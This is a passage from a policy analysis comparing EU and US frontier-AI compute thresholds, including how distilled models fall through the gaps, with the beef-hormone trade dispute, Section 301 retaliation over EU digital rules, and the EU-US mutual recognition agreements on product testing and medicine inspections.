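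The three American state laws use computation more rigidly. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2026, New York amended its law to replace a test based on computing costs with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) gives the same two figures for Illinois. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside all three laws, even if tests show it to be dangerous.

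Capability matters at a later stage, because large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They set these thresholds themselves, and several had already done so voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which all tie stronger security and release controls to what a model can do.

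Legislators used training computation to decide which developers are covered for much the same reasons that made genetic engineering a convenient trigger. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, while capability tests come late and their results depend on how hard the testers try. But the computation threshold is going out of date faster than the crop definition did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer near the frontier. It also notes that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

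Fixed thresholds can also miss dangerous models. A model can do better on hard problems if it spends more computation on each answer, by reasoning at length or trying many times, and this computation does not count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that works longer on each answer. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the problem is real because every regime the paper compares sets its threshold by training computation alone.

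### A model and its smaller copy

Distillation is another way to stay under the compute threshold. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. For example, a developer might train a large model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, then distil a smaller one with nearly the same abilities using 2 × 10²⁴.

The large model used three times the EU's threshold amount of computation, so the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk. The small model itself used only a fifth of the threshold. But *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission still treats a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it met the test. If the large model's computation also counts toward the small model's total for systemic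 risk, that total is 3.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption covers the small model too. The developer could contest both presumptions, perhaps successfully, because by late 2026 the most advanced models had used far more computation and could do more.

Neither model reaches 10²⁶, so the state laws cover neither, however rich the developer is. The American gap shows up with models ten times larger:

| Model | Computation in its own training | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
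|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 3 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Outside the law |
| Small model distilled from it | 2 × 10²⁴ | Presumed systemic risk if the large model's computation counts | Outside the law |
| Large model, ten times bigger | 3 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Small model distilled from that one | 2 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Probably outside the law |

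The last entry depends on how a court would read the state laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the total includes computation for fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer that trims and retrains the large model has arguably modified it, but one that trains a new model on its outputs arguably has not. The version New York's legislature first passed settled the point by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. New York dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition.

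A capability threshold would treat the large and small models almost identically, as their users would. It would also cover a copy made by an outside company that had bought access to the original. That company might not know how much computation the original took, so it might be unable to do the EU's calculation properly.

### Will the mismatch harden?

Europe and the United States again have mismatched regulatory triggers, with AI thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. In the crop dispute the mismatch lasted for decades, and a pessimist would expect the same for AI. Once companies have built their compliance systems around one definition, changing it brings new costs and another political fight.

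The comparison is limited, partly because the difference in thresholds affects different companies. The American crops that Europe refused were the exporters' main products, whereas the big American developers' flagship models are mostly above both thresholds, so those companies have little to gain from moving the European one. The models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ come from smaller or later developers, some of them European. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The dispute is therefore at least as much within Europe as across the Atlantic.

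The EU's definition of genetically modified crops also gained supporters who cared about the method itself. Organic farmers built their standards on it, shops sold food as free of modified ingredients, and many voters disliked the technology. Hardly anyone objects to using 10²⁵ operations to train an AI model. The threshold is a proxy for capability, and officials can replace it without offending beliefs of that kind.

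The compute threshold should also be quicker to change. The EU needed a full legislative procedure to reform its crop rules, but under Article 51 the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. A threshold set in guidance can change even faster. The Commission's guidelines use computation to indicate which models count as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records a figure of 10²² in the consultation paper of spring 2025, and the final text that July raised it to 10²³.

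The more important number, the systemic-risk threshold, was still 10²⁵ in the official text after the amendments of late July. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Delay is a problem here too, because a long list of unremarkable models would stretch the AI Office's small evaluation unit.

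American states have given themselves less room to update their definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and each year after, but only the legislature can make them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation as they narrowed the bill. Illinois will get its first official recommendations in 2029. New York's amendment shows that a state can change its trigger within months to match another state, though it changed the test for developers and kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models. The only federal compute threshold, in a 2023 executive order, ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

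Governments can change compute thresholds much faster than they changed the crop rules, but they have been slow to do so. The record so far suggests that the mismatch will probably last a few years rather than several decades. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in 2026, but Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's law would cover nearly all of those too, so the gap would narrow even if the thresholds stayed the same.

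Even if the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶ to match the American one, distilled models would remain in dispute. A small American model distilled from a flagship could still be subject to full evaluation in Europe and to no frontier law at home, because the two sides count the flagship's computation differently. These small models are cheap to run and widely used, so a European order against one would be more likely to draw a complaint from Washington than the choice of threshold would.

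## Trade retaliation: from beef tariffs to digital rules

If the Commission ordered an American model off the market, the United States could respond with tariffs long before a WTO panel looked at the evidence. It did this in 1989, when it began taxing European products such as ham and tinned tomatoes to make the EU drop its ban on hormone-treated beef, but the ban outlasted the tariffs. In July 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs over a European fine on Google.

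### How retaliation is supposed to work

A government that retaliates usually puts tariffs on goods that have nothing to do with the rule it dislikes. If the EU bans beef from hormone-treated cattle, for example, the United States puts a tariff on European mustard, hoping that mustard makers who lose American customers will press their own government to give way. Officials therefore look for products whose makers have political influence in the countries that support the rule. They also prefer goods that their own shoppers can easily replace, because a tariff raises prices at home.

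WTO-authorised tariffs are meant to restore a balance, not to punish, so a country can impose them only after winning a case, and they cannot exceed the trade it lost.

Section 301 has neither restriction. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opens an investigation by publishing a notice. It must ask the foreign government for consultations, and it takes public comments and usually holds a hearing. When USTR (2026) opened a case on German drug prices, it invited comments until 10 August and set the hearing for 22 September. USTR then decides whether the foreign practice burdens American commerce and is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. A practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking any treaty. If the practice meets this test, USTR can impose tariffs on any goods from that country or restrict its services.

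The EU challenged Section 301 at the WTO in the late 1990s. A WTO panel accepted the law because the United States promised not to decide such cases ahead of the WTO's own procedure. The United States mostly kept that promise for two decades. From 1995 until the first Trump administration, American officials used Section 301 mainly to prepare WTO cases, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The first Trump administration opened six Section 301 investigations, two of which led to tariffs. The tariffs on European goods followed a WTO ruling on aircraft subsidies, and the United States suspended them in 2021. The United States imposed the tariffs on Chinese goods without such a ruling. A WTO panel found in 2020 that they broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear the case.

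### The beef tariffs in numbers

The hormone dispute included both kinds of retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* records that in 1987 the United States announced 100% tariffs on about $100 million of European goods a year, then suspended them. The EU delayed full enforcement of its ban until 1 January 1989, and on that day the United States imposed 100% tariffs on about $93 million of goods a year without any international ruling. These tariffs lasted until May 1996, when the EU asked for a WTO panel on them.

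The second round came after the EU lost the hormone case and missed its 13 May 1999 deadline to comply. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, and Canada against 75 million Canadian dollars. The arbitrators estimated how much more beef each country would have sold without the ban, and allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $116.8 million of imports a year and Canada on 11.3 million Canadian dollars.

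In July 1999 USTR put 100% tariffs on a list of goods that included pork, goose pâté, Roquefort cheese, truffles, onions, Dijon mustard and French chocolate. It mainly targeted France, Germany, Italy and Denmark, and spared the United Kingdom, which had indicated support for lifting the ban. American imports of the listed goods fell from about $130 million a year in 1997 and 1998 to under $15 million in 2008. Imports of meat products fell from $20.9 million in 1998 to $1.1 million in 2000. Cheese imports fell by only about half, presumably because some Americans kept buying Roquefort at the higher price.

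The tariffs were a disaster for the companies on the list but a very small loss for the EU. The United States bought about $195 billion of goods from the EU in 1999, and the authorised amount was roughly 0.06% of that. Some of the people the tariffs hurt blamed the United States instead of Brussels. In August 1999 José Bové, a French farmer whose sheep's milk went into Roquefort, became a national celebrity after leading a group that dismantled a half-built McDonald's in Millau.

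In 2000, Congress passed a law requiring USTR to change the list regularly, a method known as carousel retaliation, so that exporters not yet on the list would also have a reason to lobby. USTR considered a change in 2006 but left the list alone on the advice of the American beef industry. It announced a new list in January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration. The new list added goods from countries that had joined the EU since 1999, along with bottled water, chewing gum and cut flowers, and raised the tariff on Roquefort to 300%. The EU called this an "escalation".

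The Obama administration twice postponed the new tariffs while the two sides negotiated, and they signed a deal on 13 May 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes a year for high-quality beef from cattle that had never received growth hormones, on top of an older quota of 11,500 tonnes that carried a 20% tariff. The United States dropped the new list but kept some of the old tariffs until May 2011, when it lifted them ahead of schedule. The EU raised the new quota to 45,000 tonnes in 2012. After Gilda Industries, an American importer of Spanish toasted bread, sued over the tariffs, an appeals court ruled in 2010 that importers could be eligible for refunds of duties paid since July 2007.

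The quota was open to other countries, and Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled most of it. In December 2016 USTR took steps toward reinstating the tariffs. The two sides settled in August 2019, when the EU agreed to reserve part of the 45,000-tonne quota for the United States, starting at 18,500 tonnes and rising to 35,000 over seven years.

The ban on hormone-treated beef stayed in force throughout. In February 2014 the EU's trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, still said the EU would not change it. The nearest thing to a concession on food safety was a 2013 decision to let slaughterhouses rinse beef carcasses with lactic acid, which addressed a separate American complaint.

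American farmers did gain sales in the EU. It bought $5 million to $6 million of American beef a year between 2000 and 2006, and nearly $260 million of fresh and chilled beef in 2015. The 2015 figure, not adjusted for inflation, is more than twice the yearly loss that the arbitrators had estimated. Not all of the increase came from the deal, because sales had already begun to climb in 2007 and 2008 as larger American slaughterhouses joined the hormone-free programme.

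The EU also probably did not need a decade of tariffs to make such an offer. In the late 1990s, the two sides discussed compensation and replacing the ban with a label. The United States, backed by most of its beef industry, rejected these ideas because it wanted the ban repealed. Between 1999 and 2009, the United States therefore changed its position more than the EU did, coming to accept a quota instead of repeal. USTR's threat to widen the list may have sped up the final negotiation, since the deal came four months later.

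### Cases in which governments gave way

The best-known study of Section 301 is a 1994 book by the economists Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They examined 72 cases and counted one as a success if the United States got at least part of what its negotiators had asked for. About half succeeded, and success was more likely against countries that depended heavily on the American market. Ten years later the economist Chad Bown applied a stricter test to trade disputes from 1973 to 1998, checking whether the accused country imported more of the disputed product afterwards. Accused countries tended to import more if they sold a large share of their exports to the complainant, and so had more to lose from retaliation.

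Most of the disputes in both studies concerned tariffs, quotas and subsidies, and few concerned safety rules with strong public support, which limits how far the findings apply here. Judging retaliation by the famous cases also creates a selection problem. A threat that works never becomes a tariff, so the cases with actual tariffs, such as beef, are mostly those in which the threat had failed.

Several governments have dropped measures under this kind of pressure, including the EU and the United States:

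| Measure | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU import rules that favoured bananas from former colonies | American tariffs on $191 million of goods from 1999, authorised by the WTO | The EU agreed to change the rules in 2001 |
| American emergency tariffs on steel | EU threat of tariffs on about $2.2 billion of goods | President Bush withdrew them in December 2003, days before the EU's deadline |
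| American tax breaks for exporters | EU tariffs from March 2004, starting at 5% and rising each month | Congress repealed the tax breaks in October 2004 |
| American labels showing the country of origin of beef and pork | Canada and Mexico won the right to retaliate against about $1 billion a year | Congress repealed the rule for both meats in December 2015, the same month |
| French tax on digital services | Section 301 tariffs on $1.3 billion of goods, suspended before they took effect | France kept the tax |
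| Canadian tax on digital services | President Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 | Canada dropped the tax two days later |

The meat labels are the closest of these to a safety rule, because Congress had adopted them to benefit consumers. Powerful American meat packers had opposed the labels for years, as American car makers and other steel users had opposed the steel tariffs. Retaliation seems to work best when it strengthens an existing domestic campaign against the measure. The hormone ban had little opposition inside the EU, and many European cattle farmers wanted to keep it because they feared cheaper American beef.

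The size of the threat also matters. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States and gave up its digital services tax within days. France faced tariffs on a limited list of goods and kept its tax, even after President Trump threatened French wine with a 100% tariff in June 2026.

### The conflict over digital rules

In July 2025 the EU accepted a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, and the two sides published the terms in a joint statement in August. The United States would charge no more than 15% on most European goods, including existing duties. For European cars this was a reduction from 27.5%. In return the EU promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. The two sides also agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not charge large internet companies for using telecoms networks. The statement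 did not mention the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that the EU's digital laws were not part of the deal.

On 16 December 2025 the US Trade Representative warned that it might restrict European service companies if the EU kept restricting American ones. It named several firms, including the delivery group DHL, the software company SAP and Mistral AI, the leading French developer of AI models, according to Transport Topics. The US objected mainly to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content.

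In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs President Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including those on the EU. The administration then used another law to impose a 10% tariff on imports from all countries, but only until 23 July. Meanwhile it opened two sets of Section 301 investigations, one into excess factory capacity in 16 economies and the other into weak bans on goods made with forced labour in 60 (Covington, *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration*, 2026). Both covered the EU, and officials openly described them as a way to replace the lost tariffs.

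At the same time, the United States was pressing the EU over its digital rules. In April the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the technology industry, proposed a Section 301 investigation in case the talks failed. On 21 July, a group of 25 members of Congress asked President Trump for trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*).

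Two days later the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act after finding that the company favoured its own shopping, hotel and transport services in search results and stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. Google had 60 days to change both practices or face further penalties. Greer objected that the EU's fines on Google now exceeded 2% of the EU budget (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, Yicai, 2026). He also said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

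In a social media post on 24 July, President Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said that the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The post did not open a case, and TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) pointed out three days later that USTR would still have to publish a notice and define the scope. USTR appears not to have published a notice for the EU's digital laws by early December.

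The administration has instead used its existing tariffs. In October it repeated a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless Brussels enforced the Digital Markets Act less strictly, according to a Politico report quoted by the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026). Unlike a new investigation, refusing to lower tariffs needs no hearing or legal finding.

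The tariff closest to taking effect is unrelated to digital rules. On 25 November USTR (2026) determined that excess capacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods from January (NewsIreland.EU, *US threatens EU with new tariffs*, 2026). The Commission rejected the finding and said the 15% ceiling must hold "including when combined with existing duties". If Washington added the new tariff to existing ones, it would breach the 2025 deal.

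The AI Act is not formally in the scope of any of these actions. The two investigations concern capacity and forced labour. The letter from Congress was about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), and President Trump complained about fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. A future notice could be worded broadly enough to include AI. USTR set a precedent in July 2025, when it opened a case against Brazil that combined digital trade, electronic payments and ethanol. That case ended in June 2026 with a finding against Brazil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*.

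### What the EU could do in reply

In July 2025 the EU approved retaliatory tariffs on about 93 billion euros of American goods, then suspended them after the Turnberry deal, before collecting any.

The other is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months, and a qualified majority of member states must then agree that coercion has taken place. If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs, and it can also limit foreign companies' access to public contracts, restrict their services or suspend some of their intellectual property rights. Offering lower steel tariffs in exchange for softer enforcement of an EU law looks very much like coercion as the instrument defines it.

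The EU did not use the instrument against the 2025 tariffs. Using it now would be a hard decision, because the governments that would have to vote for it include those whose exporters have most to lose from an American response. But it would change the dispute, because the United States sells Europe over 100 billion euros more in services each year than it buys. Neither side threatened services in the beef dispute.

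### Would Washington use tariffs against AI safety rules?

The law would not stop it, because Section 301 covers services and the word "unreasonable" gives a president wide discretion. Yan Guangpu, an anti-dumping specialist interviewed by 冯, argued that the section had become a general tool of economic retaliation. USTR's recent targets support his view. They include German drug prices, and in October USTR was also considering whether the EU's carbon import tax harms American producers (Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*).

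A government also needs a strong enough reason to retaliate. The United States retaliated over beef because its ranchers were almost completely shut out of a rich market, and it threatened to retaliate over digital rules because its companies received large fines. The AI Act has so far produced neither. Responding to the AI Office's requests for documents takes some of a developer's lawyers' time, which is too small a burden to start a trade war. For a company of Google's size, though, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be around $12 billion, more than ten times the July fine. The Commission would be unlikely to go near the maximum in an early case, but even a fine of a few hundred million euros would resemble those that led Washington to threaten retaliation over digital rules.

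Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all build general-purpose models, and after years of complaining about EU regulation they would also know which officials to contact. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, calling it legally uncertain. Developers that signed would find it more awkward to describe the same duties as an unfair trade practice, although they could still object to a particular order.

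The American case for retaliatory tariffs would be weakest if the EU acted against a model that CAISI had also found dangerous. In the beef dispute, USTR could argue that hormone-treated beef was safe because American regulators had approved it and Americans ate it every day. It would not face this problem if the EU acted over missing paperwork, or punished an American company but not a European one for the same conduct.

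Tariff threats over the AI Act are therefore likely if the Commission fines a large American company, and fairly unlikely while it only asks questions and conducts evaluations. It is harder to predict whether a threat would become a tariff. After the Google fine, four months passed without even a formal investigation.

### Would tariffs change the rules?

The beef case suggests that they would not, but it is weak evidence because the amounts were so small. EU countries exported more than 500 billion euros of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would add about 5 billion euros a year in duty, roughly 40 times the value of all the trade that the American beef tariffs covered. The 1999 tariffs hurt makers of cheese and mustard, but tariffs on all goods in 2026 would also hurt Germany's car industry, which would quickly get a hearing in Berlin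 and Brussels.

The 2025 deal is the best evidence of what pressure on that scale can do. The EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports and promised to remove many of its own tariffs, without retaliating. But it kept its digital laws, and it fined Google a year later despite repeated warnings. The fine was about 0.25% of the company's annual revenue, though the law allows up to 10%. Trade pressure may have kept the fine low, or the Commission may have thought it proportionate.

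The EU's AI rules have fewer natural defenders than its hormone ban had. European cattle farmers gained from keeping American beef out, but European AI developers gain little from the AI Act because it covers them too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. If retaliation works by helping a rule's domestic opponents, as it did with American meat labels, it could also work against the AI Act.

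The EU's laws on human rights and environmental standards in supply chains are a recent example. In the 2025 joint statement, the EU promised to keep these laws from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. It then narrowed them under pressure from businesses, and in August 2026 the United States said that this did not go far enough (Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026)). European companies had wanted the change anyway, so it is unclear how much of it was due to US pressure.

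On the other hand, an open threat can make a rule harder to change. A European politician who weakened an AI safety law the week after an American tariff announcement would appear to have given in, and President Trump has usually made his threats very publicly. Supporters of the AI Act could also point to specific dangers, particularly if an incident had just occurred, which supporters of the ban on hormone-treated beef could not do.

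The text of the law matters less here than in the beef dispute because the Commission could satisfy Washington without changing it. To lift the hormone ban, ministers would have had to vote in public for a new directive. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself decides whether to open an evaluation, how large a fine to impose and how long to talk to a developer before acting. It could enforce the Act less strictly against American companies without announcing it, and outsiders might not notice for years. The American demand over the Digital Markets Act already concerns enforcement rather than the text of the law. Slower and softer enforcement of the AI Act is quite likely, but formal repeal or amendment of the duties on frontier models looks unlikely under any plausible tariff.

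American AI companies might themselves want restraint, because they sell heavily in Europe and the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument to restrict the services that a tariff was meant to protect. The ranchers who advised USTR against a new list in 2006 had much less to lose, since they sold almost nothing to the EU then.

A compromise like the beef quota is also possible. In 2009 the EU kept its rule and American farmers raised some cattle to meet it, because European buyers would pay for hormone-free beef. A developer could similarly offer Europe a version of its model with the disputed ability removed or restricted to approved customers, while selling the full version elsewhere. This would be much cheaper than keeping separate herds, and neither government would have to admit that the other was right about the risk.

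## Mutual recognition and equivalence: where they worked and where they failed

Under the 2009 beef quota, the EU accepts certificates from the US Department of Agriculture that cattle never received growth hormones. European inspectors cannot monitor the animals throughout their lives on American farms, so the department runs a programme to verify this. The two governments agreed on this arrangement without settling their dispute about hormones.

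Exporters have to show that their products meet foreign rules, and repeating tests abroad costs money. Young points out that this deters small firms most, because they have few sales over which to spread the cost. Duplicate factory inspections also take up regulators' staff time. The arrangements that Europe and the United States have made to avoid this duplication are the obvious precedent for sharing tests of frontier AI models, but several failed.

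### Four ways to avoid checking twice

Two governments can adopt a common rule, which removes the reason for most border checks but usually requires one side to give up writing its own. In November 2026, for example, the EU and the United Kingdom finished negotiating an agreement under which the UK will follow EU food safety rules again (Whitworth 2026, *EU and UK agree to cut food safety controls*). The EU and the United States have never seriously tried to replace existing rules with common ones. They have made a few attempts in areas neither had regulated yet, and Young considers standards for electric vehicles the most significant result.

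Under mutual recognition, each side keeps its own rules but accepts the other's tests, inspections or certificates. For example, an American laboratory can test a radio against the European rules, and the EU accepts the laboratory's certificate. The radio still has to meet the European rules, so Europe gives up no protection as long as the laboratory does its work properly.

Equivalence goes further, because the importing government accepts goods made under the exporter's own rules if it judges that those rules reach the same level of protection. The SPS Agreement obliges governments to do this for food if the exporter can objectively demonstrate that its measures reach the importer's level. Consumer groups often distrust equivalence because they expect companies to follow whichever rule is easier.

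A regulator can also decide case by case whether to use another regulator's work, without committing to accept it. The FDA did this during the COVID-19 pandemic with inspection reports from countries that had no recognition agreement with it. This was slow because staff had to judge each report separately. One report was three pages long and had too little detail to use, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office.

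### The 1998 agreement, sector by sector

The EU and the United States tried mutual recognition on a large scale in 1998. The treaty text in NIST's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) has a short framework and six annexes, one for each sector. Under its preamble, reprinted in the US Commerce Department's *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, recognition must offer an assurance "equivalent to the assurance offered by the Party's own procedures". Regulators therefore had to be satisfied with the other side's testers before anything changed for exporters.

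Only three of the six annexes became operational in their original form, according to Young:

| Sector | Who checks in the EU | Who checks in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Private bodies at first, later mostly the manufacturer | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or private bodies it accepts | Operated |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Mostly the manufacturer | The FCC, private bodies or the manufacturer | Operated |
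| Recreational craft | Private bodies for many boats | The manufacturer | Operated |
| Electrical safety | The manufacturer | Private laboratories that the workplace safety agency recognises | Never operated |
| Medical devices | Private bodies for all but the simplest devices | The FDA | Never operated |
| Medicines manufacturing | National government inspectors | FDA inspectors | Not fully implemented until the two sides rewrote it in 2017 |

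Mutual recognition suited telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, which means that a device does not disturb others with stray radio signals and can tolerate theirs. The tests for both measure physical quantities, so two competent laboratories should get nearly the same reading from the same radio. The FCC was also preparing to let private American bodies certify equipment, so accepting European ones was a small further step.

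The boat annex mainly benefited American builders, who could now get the certificate they needed to sell in Europe from a US body. European builders gained little because the US Coast Guard already let manufacturers certify their own boats. The trade was small and few people worried about it, so neither government had much reason to object.

The annex on electrical safety failed, although the subject looked equally technical. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many electrical products used in workplaces to be approved by a laboratory that it has recognised. It insisted that European laboratories apply one by one, as American laboratories did, and would not rely on a European government's endorsement. The EU had nothing to offer in return, because American exporters of ordinary electrical goods could already declare for themselves that their products met EU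 rules.

The medical devices annex would have let European bodies review some lower-risk devices for the FDA and inspect the factories that made them. In Europe, manufacturers hire private companies to do this work, whereas the FDA relied mainly on its own staff. The annex was 65 pages long, compared with nine for the recreational craft annex, but the detail did not make up for the difference between the two systems. The agreement still does not cover medical devices, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for the 2025 fiscal year.

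Young attributes the failures to the two sides' very different systems for certifying products. American regulators' incentives probably also contributed. Trade officials had negotiated the agreement to help exporters, but the FDA and OSHA had to carry it out, and Congress would blame them if a European certificate turned out to be wrong.

### How the medicines agreement came back

Inspections of medicine factories check for good manufacturing practice, which includes clean equipment, accurate records and proper testing of each batch. They are separate from the decision on whether a drug works and may go on sale, so the US and the EU could accept each other's inspections and still make their own decisions on drug approval.

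By the 2010s the FDA had strong reasons to try again. Drug manufacturing had moved abroad, and in 2015 the agency carried out more foreign inspections than domestic ones. The FDA and European authorities sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even when it had a good record. In 2012 Congress authorised the FDA to recognise inspections by capable foreign regulators. The same law let the agency share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them.

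Each side then examined the other in a somewhat different way. According to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), the EU invited the agency in September 2014 to observe its audits of its own national authorities. Auditors scored each authority on 78 indicators, mostly from an international scheme for medicines inspectors, and watched its staff inspect factories. FDA experts observed the auditors, then made their own assessment from the country's laws, sample inspection reports, training records and rules on conflicts of interest. The agency also required each government to promise confidentiality in writing.

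The EU and the United States rewrote the medicines annex in March 2017, after nearly three years of joint work, according to the FDA's announcement. The EU had to assess only one American agency and finished in mid-2017. The FDA had to assess 28 countries, because EU law leaves each of them some freedom in how it inspects. Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with eight countries, including the United Kingdom, then still an EU member.

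The FDA added the others in batches. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) dates the recognition of Germany to June 2019 and of Slovakia, the last, to 11 July 2019. Covering every country took almost five years from the first invitation. Even then, the FDA accepted inspections by Malta and Slovakia for only some kinds of product, and it still does not rely on either for sterile medicines, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Veterinary medicines needed another round of assessments, which lasted until 29 May 2026. Vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma were still outside the arrangement in June 2026.

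Each regulator recognises the other's findings of fact but decides for itself how to respond. The FDA can read a French report on a factory in Lyon and take different action from the French authorities, or send its own inspectors. If two inspections of a factory disagree, the regulators discuss why. A bad report also has different consequences on each side. A European statement of non-compliance means that the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU, while an FDA warning letter is only a notice of violations. Since July 2019, importers of American medicines have not had to retest each batch in the EU if the manufacturer has already tested it in the United States.

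### How many inspections it avoided

By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). European authorities had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. The agency said in its annual report for 2019, quoted in *MRA* on the trade site GMP Compliance, that it had cut routine inspections in the EU by 25%.

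The GAO's audit found that the FDA used European reports in place of its own inspections about 100 times in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 times in 2023. This helped while the agency was losing investigators faster than it could hire them. It carried out 36% fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019.

The more recent figures are hard to interpret. An FDA report on drug quality counted a record 198 partner inspections in 2024, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA*. The next edition, FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, counted only 61 in 2025. But for the same year the agency told Congress it had recognised 368 routine inspections by EU authorities. The report to Congress also covers animal drugs and some biological products, which may account for part of the difference. It lists 199 routine inspections by the FDA itself in the EU, including those of medical device factories.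 By this count, the agency now relies on European inspectors more often than it sends its own.

The FDA still has reasons to inspect a European factory itself, for example if an informant has asked for confidentiality or the case is likely to end in court. Europe also regulates sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as cosmetics, so its inspectors may not have examined factories making these products as the FDA would.

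The FDA and EU authorities have found it harder to rely on each other's inspections in third countries. The FDA used European reports on factories in places such as India and China about 30 times in 2021 but fewer than five times in 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less. EU authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States since October 2025, but they decide case by case whether to do so.

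All these figures count inspections, so they can't show whether medicines became safer. A committee of the US National Academies examined recognition agreements around the world, some of them decades old, and found surprisingly little data on how well they had worked. The agreement has clearly saved regulators duplicate work, but there is much less evidence that it did so without missing bad factories.

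### The chicken that nobody voted for

American poultry plants often rinse carcasses in a chemical solution, such as chlorine dioxide or peroxyacids, to kill bacteria. Since 1997 the EU has allowed processors to use only water unless it has approved another substance. European officials mainly objected that a chemical wash at the end could hide poor hygiene earlier, and argued that farms and slaughterhouses should keep birds clean at every stage.

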